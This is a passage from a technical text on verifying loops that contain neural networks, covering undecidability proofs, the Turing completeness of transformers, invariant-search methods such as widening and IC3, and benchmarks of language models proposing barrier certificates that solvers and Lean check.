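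## What no algorithm can decide about these loops

Some failures in earlier sections came from a template that was too simple or a verifier that ran out of time. Better tools could fix many of these, but no tool can settle every case. Schilling and Zimmermann's *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every loop containing a ReLU network, whether the loop ever reaches a bad state. The paper shows how to turn any computer program into such a loop, so an algorithm that could decide this for every loop could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible.

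### A program written as a network

The proof uses a very simple kind of program, the two-counter machine. It has numbered lines and two counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. Besides "stop", there are three instructions:

- add 1 to a counter;
- subtract 1 from a counter, unless it is already 0;
- if a counter is 0, jump to a given line, and otherwise go on to the next one.

These programs can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited memory can, though very slowly. One counter can hold several numbers at once, for example storing a, b and c as 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ, while the other provides scratch space for multiplying and dividing by 2, 3 or 5. Marvin Minsky proved that no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops. The reason is the same as for ordinary programs. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that applies it to the program's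 own text and does the opposite of what it predicts.

Take a program with counters c and d, both starting at 0:

- line 0: add 1 to c;
- line 1: if d is 0, jump to line 0;
- line 2: stop.

Its state consists of three numbers, the current line p and the two counters. To build the jump on line 1 out of ReLUs, we first need a signal e that is 1 when p = 1 and 0 when p is any other whole number. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, give a formula for such tests, which here becomes

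e = ReLU(ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − 1)).

A second signal, z = ReLU(e − d), is 1 only if the program is on line 1 and d is 0. The next line is p + e − 2z.

| Current line p | Counter d | e | z | p + e − 2z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (jump) |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 (next line) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no change) |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 (no change) |

The other instructions are easier. Line 0 has its own signal, e₀, which the network adds to both p and c. To subtract 1 from c, it would compute ReLU(c − e) with the signal for that line. The network evaluates all instructions at every step, but only the one on the current line changes anything. For the whole program, one step is

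p' = p + e₀ + e − 2z, c' = c + e₀, d' = d.

Repeating the step runs the program. On the "stop" line all signals are 0, so the state no longer changes. If we call every state with p = 2 bad, the loop reaches a bad state exactly when the program stops.

Schilling and Zimmermann's construction works for any program, and the resulting network always has three inputs, three outputs, integer weights and six hidden layers. Longer programs only make the layers wider. There is a single starting state, and the plant's next state is just the controller's output. Researchers already knew that a sufficiently complicated plant makes the question undecidable even without a controller, but here the undecidability comes entirely from the network.

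The problem remains undecidable even with only one hidden layer. The layers of the original network then sit side by side, and each passes its result to the next, so the loop takes seven steps to do the work of one. Seven extra values track which step is due, so that an intermediate result can't count as reaching the target. However, the number of inputs and outputs now grows with the program.

### Earlier constructions with recurrent networks

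The idea of running a program inside a recurrent network is much older. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, used ReLUs capped at 1, which keep every neuron's value between 0 and 1. They stored a count s as the fraction q = 1 − 2^−s, so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Adding 1 to the count replaces q with q/2 + 1/2, and subtracting 1 replaces it with 2q − 1. Bounding the memory therefore doesn't prevent undecidability if its values can be arbitrarily close together.

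Their construction also gives a universal network, which can run any program supplied as its input. It needs fewer than 100,000 neurons. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) reduced the number to about 1,000. For that fixed network, no algorithm can decide for every input whether a given neuron ever outputs 1. The question is decidable if every neuron outputs only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states.

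Hyötyniemi's *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) describes a network that uses the uncapped ReLU, with one neuron for each variable and each program line, plus two more for each jump. A value of 1 moves from line to line to mark the current instruction. Hyötyniemi concluded that no general algorithm can analyse stability, so the limit also applies to the convergence proofs that engineers seek with Lyapunov functions. Schilling and Zimmermann say their own construction is mainly useful for teaching, since a recurrent network is in effect a control loop without a plant.

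### Safe loops without a usable invariant

These results limit proofs of safety more than they limit the search for violations. If a two-counter program stops, running its network will eventually show this. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this search to whole regions of starting states and to plants that switch between linear rules. As in set propagation, an algorithm can compute the exact reachable set after each step and check whether it contains any bad states.

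No procedure can confirm safety in the same sense, eventually finishing with a proof for every safe loop, even if it is allowed to run forever on unsafe ones. If one existed, we could run it alongside the search for violations. Every loop is either safe or unsafe, so one of the two would always finish, and together they would decide whether any given loop is safe, which is impossible.

It follows that if a program can list descriptions of the sets in a class one after another, and can check initiation, consecution and exclusion for each, then some safe loops have no invariant in that class. Otherwise, a program could confirm the safety of any safe loop by trying the sets in turn until one passed. Each such class in fact lacks invariants for infinitely many safe loops, because a program could store a list of finitely many exceptions. For ReLU loops, such classes include finite unions of polyhedra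 with rational coefficients and the level sets of ReLU networks of any size with rational weights. The latter include many of the barrier functions described earlier.

Combining methods doesn't avoid the problem, since a program can merge two lists into one. The same argument applies to k-induction with ever larger k, and to candidate invariants proposed by a language model, if an algorithm checks each candidate. The reachable set is an invariant for every safe loop, but it may have no description in the class. A richer language, such as formulas with multiplication and statements about all whole numbers, can describe the reachable set of every two-counter program, but no algorithm can check the three obligations for every formula in that language.

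Choosing a different class of invariants for each loop does not always help, because some safe loops have no computable invariant that proves them safe. Blass and Gurevich (2001), in *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*, give an example with one loop and three variables, all starting at 0, whose arithmetic consists of adding 1, doubling, and halving with rounding down. The program never stops, but for any invariant that proves this, no algorithm can tell which states belong to the invariant.

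The proof uses the sentences that one can prove or refute from the standard axioms for whole numbers. The program's reachable states encode the provable sentences, and the states from which it would stop encode the refutable ones. An invariant must contain every reachable state and no state that leads to a stop. A test for membership in the invariant would therefore separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which logicians had already shown no algorithm can do.

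A referee suggested to Blass and Gurevich that a two-counter machine would allow simpler arithmetic. With Schilling and Zimmermann's construction, such a machine gives a fixed ReLU loop that is safe, though no finite union of rational polyhedra can prove it. No ReLU barrier function with rational weights can prove it either, because evaluating the function shows whether a state is in its level set.

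### Counters that cannot test for zero

A vector addition system has no jump instruction. Each step adds one of finitely many fixed vectors to a list of counters, and a step that would take a counter below 0 is not available. The system can't do one thing when a counter is 0 and another when it is not, which z made possible in the network. Leroux (2010), in *The General Vector Addition System Reachability Problem by Presburger Inductive Invariants*, proved that every such system that can't reach a given state has a semilinear inductive invariant that excludes that state. A semilinear set is a finite union of sets, each made up of a base point and all the points you can get by adding certain vectors to it any number of times.

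A program can list and check semilinear sets, so the argument above now works in the other direction. One search tries all runs, the other tries all semilinear sets, and one of them must succeed. *A Forward-Only Construction of Semilinear Inductive Invariants for VAS* (Bizière, Leroux and Sutre, 2026) gives the example of a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 5 or 6 at each step. The set of all non-negative whole numbers except 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 13 and 14 proves that the counter never equals 14. The counter could get to 14 only from 8 or 9, and to those only from 2, 3 or 4, which it can't reach.

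This problem is decidable but Ackermann-complete, so the time required in the worst case grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

### Text as unlimited memory

A language model can use its own text as memory instead of counters. In a transformer, attention lets each position take in information from other tokens, and what one can prove depends on the form of attention. Softmax attention gives some weight to every token, while hard attention uses only the token or tokens with the highest score. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that only softmax attention is widely used, but many proofs assume hard attention because it is easier to analyse.

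A model of computation is Turing complete if it can carry out every computation that a computer program can. Researchers usually prove that transformers are Turing complete by showing that they can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces the technique to Pérez and colleagues. Their transformer generates one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new internal state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To continue, the transformer must look up what the machine last wrote at its current position on the tape, which attention can do.

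Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, adapted this to the decoder-only design of current language models. Their construction simulates t steps with t intermediate tokens. They assume hard attention that leaves out the current token, a modified normalisation step, and numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time.

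Two later papers dropped some of these assumptions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved the result for softmax attention, provided the model also receives information about the distances between tokens. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) used hard attention and kept the number of parameters and their precision fixed. In this construction, the context window acts as a queue that holds the machine's tape. Each generation step drops the oldest token and appends an updated one, so the whole tape passes through the window repeatedly. The window only has to be as long as the memory the computation needs, but the generated text is much longer. A computation with a million steps and 1,000 memory cells could take on the order of a billion tokens.

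Li and Wang's result also covers a universal machine, so one set of weights can run any program described in the prompt. If the context window can be as long as the program requires, no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether this model ever finishes under greedy decoding. If a text ends, running the model will eventually show it, but no general procedure can identify every text that goes on forever. The termination guarantees in earlier sections avoid this obstacle by changing the model or limiting the number of tokens.

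Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that proofs of this kind describe a family of models, with longer windows or higher precision for longer inputs. A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so what it can compute depends on how the surrounding program handles text that no longer fits:

- If the program replaces old text with a summary, the model has only a fixed amount of working memory.
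- If the model reads from the front of a long text and the program appends each new token to the end, the working memory can be as large as the input.
- If the program gives the model access to unlimited outside storage in a suitable way, the whole system can be Turing complete.

Cui and colleagues add that a program able to run Python code makes the system Turing complete whatever the model contributes.

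A longer window alone would not remove the limits of fixed precision. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with unlimited intermediate text. When the length is great enough, its position signals start to repeat and small attention weights round to 0. This doesn't contradict Li and Wang, who adjust the position signals when they lengthen the window. Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent made of such transformers, a memory and simple tools is Turing complete. The undecidable questions about generation therefore apply more naturally to agents with external memory than to a model on its own.

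### Inputs of unlimited length

Verification can be undecidable even if the model only classifies text. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether a given network accepts any input, of any length. An example is checking whether a filter accepts any message in which a keyword isn't followed by its required value. For a recurrent model, satisfiability is a reachability problem with unrestricted inputs.

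Alsmann and Lange prove that the problem is undecidable for state-space models, in which the recurrent part of each layer is linear. In their proof, the input text lists the steps of a supposed run of a two-counter program, and the network adds up the changes to the counters and checks that each step was allowed. The network accepts some text exactly when the program has a run that stops. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange had earlier used tiling puzzles to prove a similar result for transformer encoders, which read a whole text and give one answer (*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, 2024).

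Limiting the length of the text or the precision of the numbers makes the problem decidable but still very hard. The easiest problems in the table are NP-complete, including checking a single pass through a ReLU network. PSPACE, NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE follow in order of increasing difficulty. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers in which each attention operation selects exactly one token.

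| Model | Precision | Length of text | Difficulty of satisfiability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer encoder with hard attention | unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the length | unlimited | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| The same | unlimited | at most n | NP-complete for moderate n, NEXPTIME-complete if n may be exponentially large | Sälzer and colleagues |
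| Transformer encoder | fixed | unlimited | decidable, at least as hard as NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer that selects one token at a time | fixed | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| State-space model | unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the length | unlimited | undecidable | Alsmann and Lange |
| State-space model with input-dependent diagonal matrices | fixed | unlimited | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and Lange |

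The third and fourth rows concern different models. Sälzer and colleagues attribute decidability at fixed precision to how little attention can do in such arithmetic, but the transformers in the fourth row can still single out one token in a text of any length.

Bergsträßer and colleagues explain how a small network can pose such a hard problem. A transformer can check that a text lists all N-bit numbers in order, with one symbol after each number, even though the text is exponentially longer than the network's description. The symbols can act as a machine's memory, and the shortest text the transformer accepts may record a run of that machine that is exponentially longer still. If that text's length grew as 2^(2^N), it would have about 10^308 tokens at N = 10. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete.

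### Finite precision

Real computers have finite memory, so a deployed network never simulates an unlimited counter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the counter c in the example program stops growing at 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number no longer changes it. Siegelmann and Sontag's fractions fail much earlier, when the result of the 25th addition rounds to exactly 1. Every subtraction after that gives 2·1 − 1 = 1, so the count never returns to 0.

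Every reachability question is decidable in principle when a system has finitely many states. As Bergsträßer and colleagues note, a recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. But even the three numbers in the example program, at 32 bits each, give 2^96 states. A computer that visited a billion states per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to visit them all.

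Finite precision also makes the reachable set finite, so every safe system has an invariant that a program can write down, though not necessarily a short one. If every safe state-space model in the last row of the table had an invariant of roughly the model's own size that a network verifier could check, deciding safety for these models would be much easier than complexity theorists believe any PSPACE-complete problem can be. So, unless they are wrong, some safe models of this kind have no short invariant that such a verifier can check.

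Moreover, most verifiers work with real numbers, for which the undecidability results apply in full.

### Why particular networks can still have proofs

Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every loop, but individual loops can still be easy. The three-line program above never stops, and its network has the simple inductive invariant 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 and d = 0. For any p between 0 and 1, including fractions, e₀ is 1 − p while e and z both equal p. The next value of p is therefore 1 − p, which is again between 0 and 1, and d stays at 0. A network verifier could check this in a single step, and the invariant excludes every state with p = 2.

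Sälzer and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule out incomplete methods, which give correct answers when they succeed but sometimes fail. Programmers have long worked under the same limitation. *Generating Loop Invariants for Program Verification by Transformation* (2017) notes that finding sufficient invariants is undecidable in general, then gives a method that finds them automatically for a wide range of programs.

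The proofs of undecidability also depend on exact arithmetic, which no physical controller has. Suppose that a loop stays in a bounded region and would remain safe even with errors of up to ε in its starting state and every later state. Then some finite union of small boxes is an inductive invariant. To construct it, let R be the set of states that the loop could reach with errors of up to ε/2, and cover R with boxes. Nearby states have nearby successors in a ReLU network, so if the boxes are small enough, a step from any point in a box ends within ε/2 of the successor of a state in R. The endpoint is therefore in R, which the boxes cover. Every point in the boxes is also within ε/2 of a state in R, so the loop could reach it with errors of up to ε, and by assumption it is safe.

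A program that tries all finite unions of boxes would eventually find this invariant, so the undecidable cases must be unbounded or have no such margin. Schilling and Zimmermann's counters have no upper limit. The memory in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction is bounded, but its fractions get so close together near 1 that even a tiny error changes the count. A controller with noisy sensors needs a margin anyway.

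Designers can also change the system, which the general problem doesn't allow. They can discard a controller whose proof fails and train another, restrict the weights so that the network is contracting, or enforce a grammar during generation. However, the theorem about boxes doesn't establish how many boxes the proof needs, and that number can grow exponentially with the dimension.

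## Why the search for an invariant fails in practice

A search can fail even when a loop has a simple invariant that a verifier could check in seconds. Automatic tools have found invariants for ordinary programs since the 1970s, helped by variables that stand for something, such as a count or a balance, and by tests in the source code that suggest which conditions matter. The memory of a trained network has no such clues to guide the search.

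Bradley's first example program, introduced in the first section, is small enough to show how three of these methods work. Each step adds 1 to x and the old value of x to y, so the states are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7) and so on. To prove that y ≥ 1 always holds, a method has to find a helper fact such as x ≥ 0.

### Widening

Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. In the simplest version, the sets are intervals, one for each variable. In the example, the analysis starts with [1, 1] for both variables. Adding the states reachable in one step widens both intervals to [1, 2]. Another step gives [1, 3] for x and [1, 4] for y, and the upper bounds would rise forever.

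In *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot (2024) recounts how he and Radhia Cousot solved this problem in the mid-1970s by pushing unstable bounds to infinity, a technique they called widening. According to the lecture notes *Abstract Interpretation*, widening an interval replaces a lower bound that falls with −∞ and an upper bound that rises with +∞, and leaves the other bounds unchanged. Each bound can jump only once, so the analysis must stop. Here it stops at x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1, an inductive invariant that proves the claim.

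Widening can also discard a bound that the proof needs. The memory cell h' = ReLU(h/2 + u) from earlier sections never exceeds 6 with inputs between −3 and 3, but its computed upper bound keeps rising, so widening moves that bound to infinity. When analyzing a program, it is often possible to recover the bound. In Cousot's example, a loop counts i up from 1 as long as i < m. Widening loses the upper limit, but another pass through the test i < m restores it, because m is in the program's text. Another pass through the memory cell leaves the bound at infinity, because half of infinity plus 3 is still infinity. The bound of 6 is the solution of h/2 + 3 = h and is not among the weights.

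Intervals also discard relations between variables. Suppose a network's memory holds the two quantities of Bradley's program as their sum p = x + y and their difference q = x − y. The step becomes

p' = 1.5p + 0.5q + 1, q' = 1 − 0.5p + 0.5q,

and the claim becomes p − q ≥ 2. In actual runs, p rises from 2 without limit and q falls from 0 without limit, so the intervals must include every p ≥ 2 and every q ≤ 0. They then also include p = 2 with q = −10, which never occurs and leads to p = −1. Lower values of q lead to even lower values of p, and those lead to high values of q, so the only intervals that no step leaves contain every number. Separate bounds on p and q can't prove the claim, although the invariant is just p + q ≥ 0 and p − q ≥ 2.

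The training loss does not favour x and y over p and q. If a network's memory updates linearly, as in state-space layers, any invertible linear change of coordinates gives the same outputs once the other weights are adjusted to match. Polytopes can preserve the relations between coordinates, but they can become too large to handle, as in the experiments on moving dots.

### IC3

*SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced IC3, an algorithm that works backwards from the bad states. It was designed for digital circuits, whose states are lists of bits. IC3 maintains a series of sets, where the i-th set contains at least every state reachable in i steps or fewer. If a state in the last set, the k-th, can reach a bad state in one step, IC3 tries to prove that this state can't be reached within k steps, and to exclude as many similar states as it can with the same argument.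 When two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an inductive invariant.

In the example program, the state (−1, 1) satisfies the claim but leads to y = 0, so the proof must exclude it. Excluding this state alone achieves little, because (−2, 1) and infinitely many others cause the same problem. If someone supplies the conditions x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, IC3 can describe the state as "x < 0 and y ≥ 1", drop the second part, and exclude every state with x < 0. This is sound because the program starts with x = 1 and never lowers x. Once x ≥ 0 is established, the claim can be proved too.

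In a circuit, each bit of a state supplies a condition, and dropping conditions excludes more states. A full description of a 100-bit state excludes only that state, but keeping just three of the bits excludes 2^97 states. A memory state such as (0.31, −1.08) has no ready-made conditions to drop. One could use bounds, so that the state (−1, 1) becomes x ≤ −1, x ≥ −1, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1. Keeping only the first bound excludes all states with x ≤ −1. If x is a whole number, the remaining states have x ≥ 0. If x can be any real number, the next counterexample may have x = −0.5, the one after that x = −0.25, and the search may never end.

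A ReLU network does provide some candidate conditions, namely whether each neuron's input is positive, but the invariant may need different ones. In the two-variable example from the first section, the neurons switch at x = 0 and y = 0, while the invariant's bounds are at 1.

IC3 also needs a fast solver. Bradley reports that a typical run on a nontrivial circuit makes tens of thousands of queries, each trivial for the solver. If a network verifier took five seconds per query, 20,000 queries would take about 28 hours.

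*Understanding IC3* describes an earlier method that works with numbers instead of bits. It looks for an inductive inequality a·x + b·y + c ≥ 0 that excludes the troublesome state. To exclude (−1, 1), it can find x ≥ 0, or p + q ≥ 0 in the mixed coordinates. Bradley concludes that extending IC3 beyond bits requires new types of condition that are very simple but expressive enough to combine into a proof.

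### Learning from examples and counterexamples

The third method tries to learn the invariant. A learner proposes a set, and a checker tests it against the three obligations. A failure of initiation gives an initial state that the set must contain, and a failure of exclusion gives a bad state that it must not contain. A failure of consecution gives a step from s to s', so any set containing s must also contain s'.

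Suppose the learner is given the first four states of the example and proposes y ≥ x and y ≥ 1, which hold in all of them. The checker returns the step from (−1, 1) to (0, 0). Since (0, 0) is a bad state, the learner has to exclude (−1, 1), which it can do by proposing x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1.

Without a checker, a false invariant can be accepted because it fits the data. After 100 steps of the program, for example, x ≤ 101 holds in every recorded state but is not an invariant. *Quokka* (2025) notes that Daikon, which infers invariants from recorded runs, may return incorrect ones for this reason. The paper adds that correct invariants are easy to generate, since any condition that is always true qualifies, but that invariants strong enough to help a proof are much harder to find.

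*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the same exchange for physical systems, with a neural network as the candidate. The docking certificates came from a loop of this kind. Learning works best when a few examples can single out a good candidate, as they can for short formulas in a few variables. A memory of 100 values has 4,950 pairs, and nothing indicates which values are related. Controllers without memory are easier because their state consists of positions and speeds, whose meaning is known, so a person could write down the braking invariant.

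### Four causes of failure

A search that ends without a proof may have failed for any of four reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Typical sign | How to confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The property is false | Every candidate fails | Find a run from an initial state to a bad state |
| The template is too weak | Every candidate fails, but no real run reaches a bad state | Show that no constants in the template work |
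| The candidate is right but too costly to check | Timeouts without a counterexample | Keep the candidate fixed and prove it with a different checker |
| Nobody can define the bad states | The proof concerns a substitute, such as a classifier's score | Find cases that people and the substitute judge differently |

A false property and a template too weak to prove a true one are easy to confuse, because both produce counterexamples to consecution. Only a run from an initial state to a violation refutes the property, and failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds. RnnVerify's undecided queries could have either cause. For some templates, a solver can show that no choice of constants gives an inductive proof. The template is then too weak, but the property may still be true. A larger template of the same type doesn't always help, since some systems that always converge have no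 polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

One such system comes from the benchmark of 105 systems in *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), which also gives the best evidence on checks that need a lot of computation. Its program used a language model to propose Lyapunov and barrier functions, and certified 81 of the systems. *LLM2Cert* then compared three ways of checking the same 81 certificates. The first used only SMT solvers, which search for counterexamples to arithmetic formulas. The second used only the proof assistant Lean, with a language model writing each proof and a small trusted program checking every step. The third sent each condition to whichever of the two seemed suitable, and tried Lean when the solvers failed.

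| Checker | Polynomial systems confirmed (of 41) | Other systems confirmed (of 40) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 18 |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 |
| Both | 41 | 40 |

The solvers alone failed to confirm 22 correct certificates, even with 15 minutes for each condition. Up to three of these failures occurred because the solvers' language couldn't express a condition. The solvers confirmed 58 certificates within 30 seconds per condition and only one more in the remaining time, so a different type of checker helped far more than a longer time limit. The experiment included only certificates that had already passed, so it can't show how many correct candidates both checkers failed to confirm.

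The solver dReal can report that a condition fails within a small tolerance, here 0.001. The condition may then be false, or it may be true by a margin smaller than the tolerance. For example, dReal may return x = 0 as a near-violation of the true condition x² ≥ 0. Cao and colleagues treat these answers as inconclusive and pass the condition to Lean.

Logs also may not show why a search failed. Cao and colleagues list the last recorded event for each of the 24 systems they couldn't certify. Ten runs ended when a Lean call or the whole run reached its time limit, six never produced a usable candidate, and one reached a rate limit on the language model's server. A reader can't tell from these events whether the property was false or the candidate was unsuitable. No procedure could classify every failure correctly, because Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem implies that even the truth of the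 property is undecidable.

The fourth cause is the lack of a formula for the bad states. A solver needs one before it can start, so this problem never appears in its output. A formula can describe text that contains a particular password, but not text that is harmful, so a proof about harm would cover only a substitute, as with the barrier functions for text. The permitted inputs can be just as hard to define. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will encounter in use usually have no precise mathematical description, so specifications often cover small regions around the training examples instead.

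### Changing the template or the network

A richer template addresses the second cause but can lead to the third. For a memory of 100 values, a linear inequality has 101 coefficients, and a quadratic one has 5,151. The usual way to check a polynomial barrier function is to write certain expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) note in *BarrierBench* that the computation this method requires grows rapidly with the number of dimensions, and that it usually handles only low-degree polynomials.

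The search is hard partly because the equations multiply the unknown barrier function by other unknown polynomials. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) describes training a language model to propose the barrier function. Once the barrier function is fixed, the remaining unknowns appear only linearly, so the check becomes a convex problem. The paper reports that this approach is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical methods.

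Changing the network can help when the property is false or checking it takes too much computation. Retraining the docking controller helped with both problems. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) also changes the training so that reachable sets are easier to compute. The proof then covers only the new network, which may perform its task less well. Changing the network doesn't help when nobody can define the bad states.

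### Invariants proposed by language models

A language model can propose an invariant from its general knowledge of mathematics and programs, without a fixed template. Wrong proposals waste time but don't make the result unsound, because a checker rejects any proposal it can't confirm.

For ordinary programs, *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* reports that models often need many attempts to produce one correct invariant. *Loop Invariant Generation* attributes its improvement mainly to reasoning models, not to the verifier. Other methods try to make better use of failed attempts. LaM4Inv, as described in *Quokka*, splits the proposals into separate conditions, filters them and combines the rest. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) gives the model feedback on individual reasoning mistakes.

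Taheri and colleagues asked language models to find barrier functions for 100 systems with up to eight variables. For 68 of these systems, the model also had to write a controller as a formula. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. The full program retrieved solutions to similar systems, tested each proposal on 5,000 sampled states, sent it to a solver and returned any counterexamples to the model. With this program, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 46.

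Many of these systems are easy, however. One that Taheri and colleagues present in detail shrinks its state a hundredfold at every step, so every disc around the origin is invariant. Cao and colleagues left 68 of the 100 systems out of their own benchmark as redundant or too simple, including all nine with five or more variables.

Cao and colleagues' result, 81 of 105 systems certified, is therefore stronger evidence. Their program used GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most five candidates and 40 minutes per system. The first candidates alone would have certified 63 of the 105. The program also certified 8 of 14 new systems with five to ten variables. Five older methods could together handle 51 of the 105 systems. They certified 19, but only 11 of those passed when Cao and colleagues checked the exact conditions. Cao and colleagues' program certified 40 of the same 51.

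One of their examples shows what the model contributes. The state (x₁, x₂) starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). It moves at the rates

x₂ + u₀ and −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁,

where the controls u₀ and u₁ lie between −1 and 1. The model proposed the disc of radius 1 around the origin as the invariant, with controls u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). To show that no run leaves the disc, one must prove that the squared distance from the origin falls everywhere on its edge. The rate of change there is

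(1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ − 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂² + 2x₁u₀ + 2x₂u₁.

On the edge, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so the first term is at most 0.7. The cosine term is never positive, and the two control terms add up to at most −1. The total is therefore at most −0.3. The solver cvc5 reached its 30-second limit on this condition, and Lean accepted the language model's third attempt at a proof. (Two other solvers couldn't handle cosines, and dReal required finite bounds on the variables. Adding the bounds −1 and 1, which hold everywhere on the edge, would have let dReal try.)

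### Loops that contain a network

Neither benchmark study tests a trained network as the controller. When a system needs a controller, the language model writes it as a short formula. The studies of program invariants concern ordinary code, and a brief literature search found no case of a language model proposing an invariant for a loop containing a trained network. The proof above depends on facts that one can read off the equations, such as 1 + cos x₁ ≥ 0. Even the small docking controller has 400 weights between its two hidden layers, and reading them doesn't reveal such facts.

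The proposed disc could still be useful if a network chose u₀ and u₁. It would remain invariant as long as the same expression stayed negative everywhere on its edge. The controls enter that condition linearly, and a verifier that handles nonlinear functions, such as α,β-CROWN, could try to prove it. This would divide the work as in the car examples, with a language model instead of a person supplying the invariant. The language model can do this because x₁ and x₂ are variables of the physical system. If the controller had a memory, the invariant would generally also have to cover the memory's values, and the language model would have only the network's weights to infer that part from.
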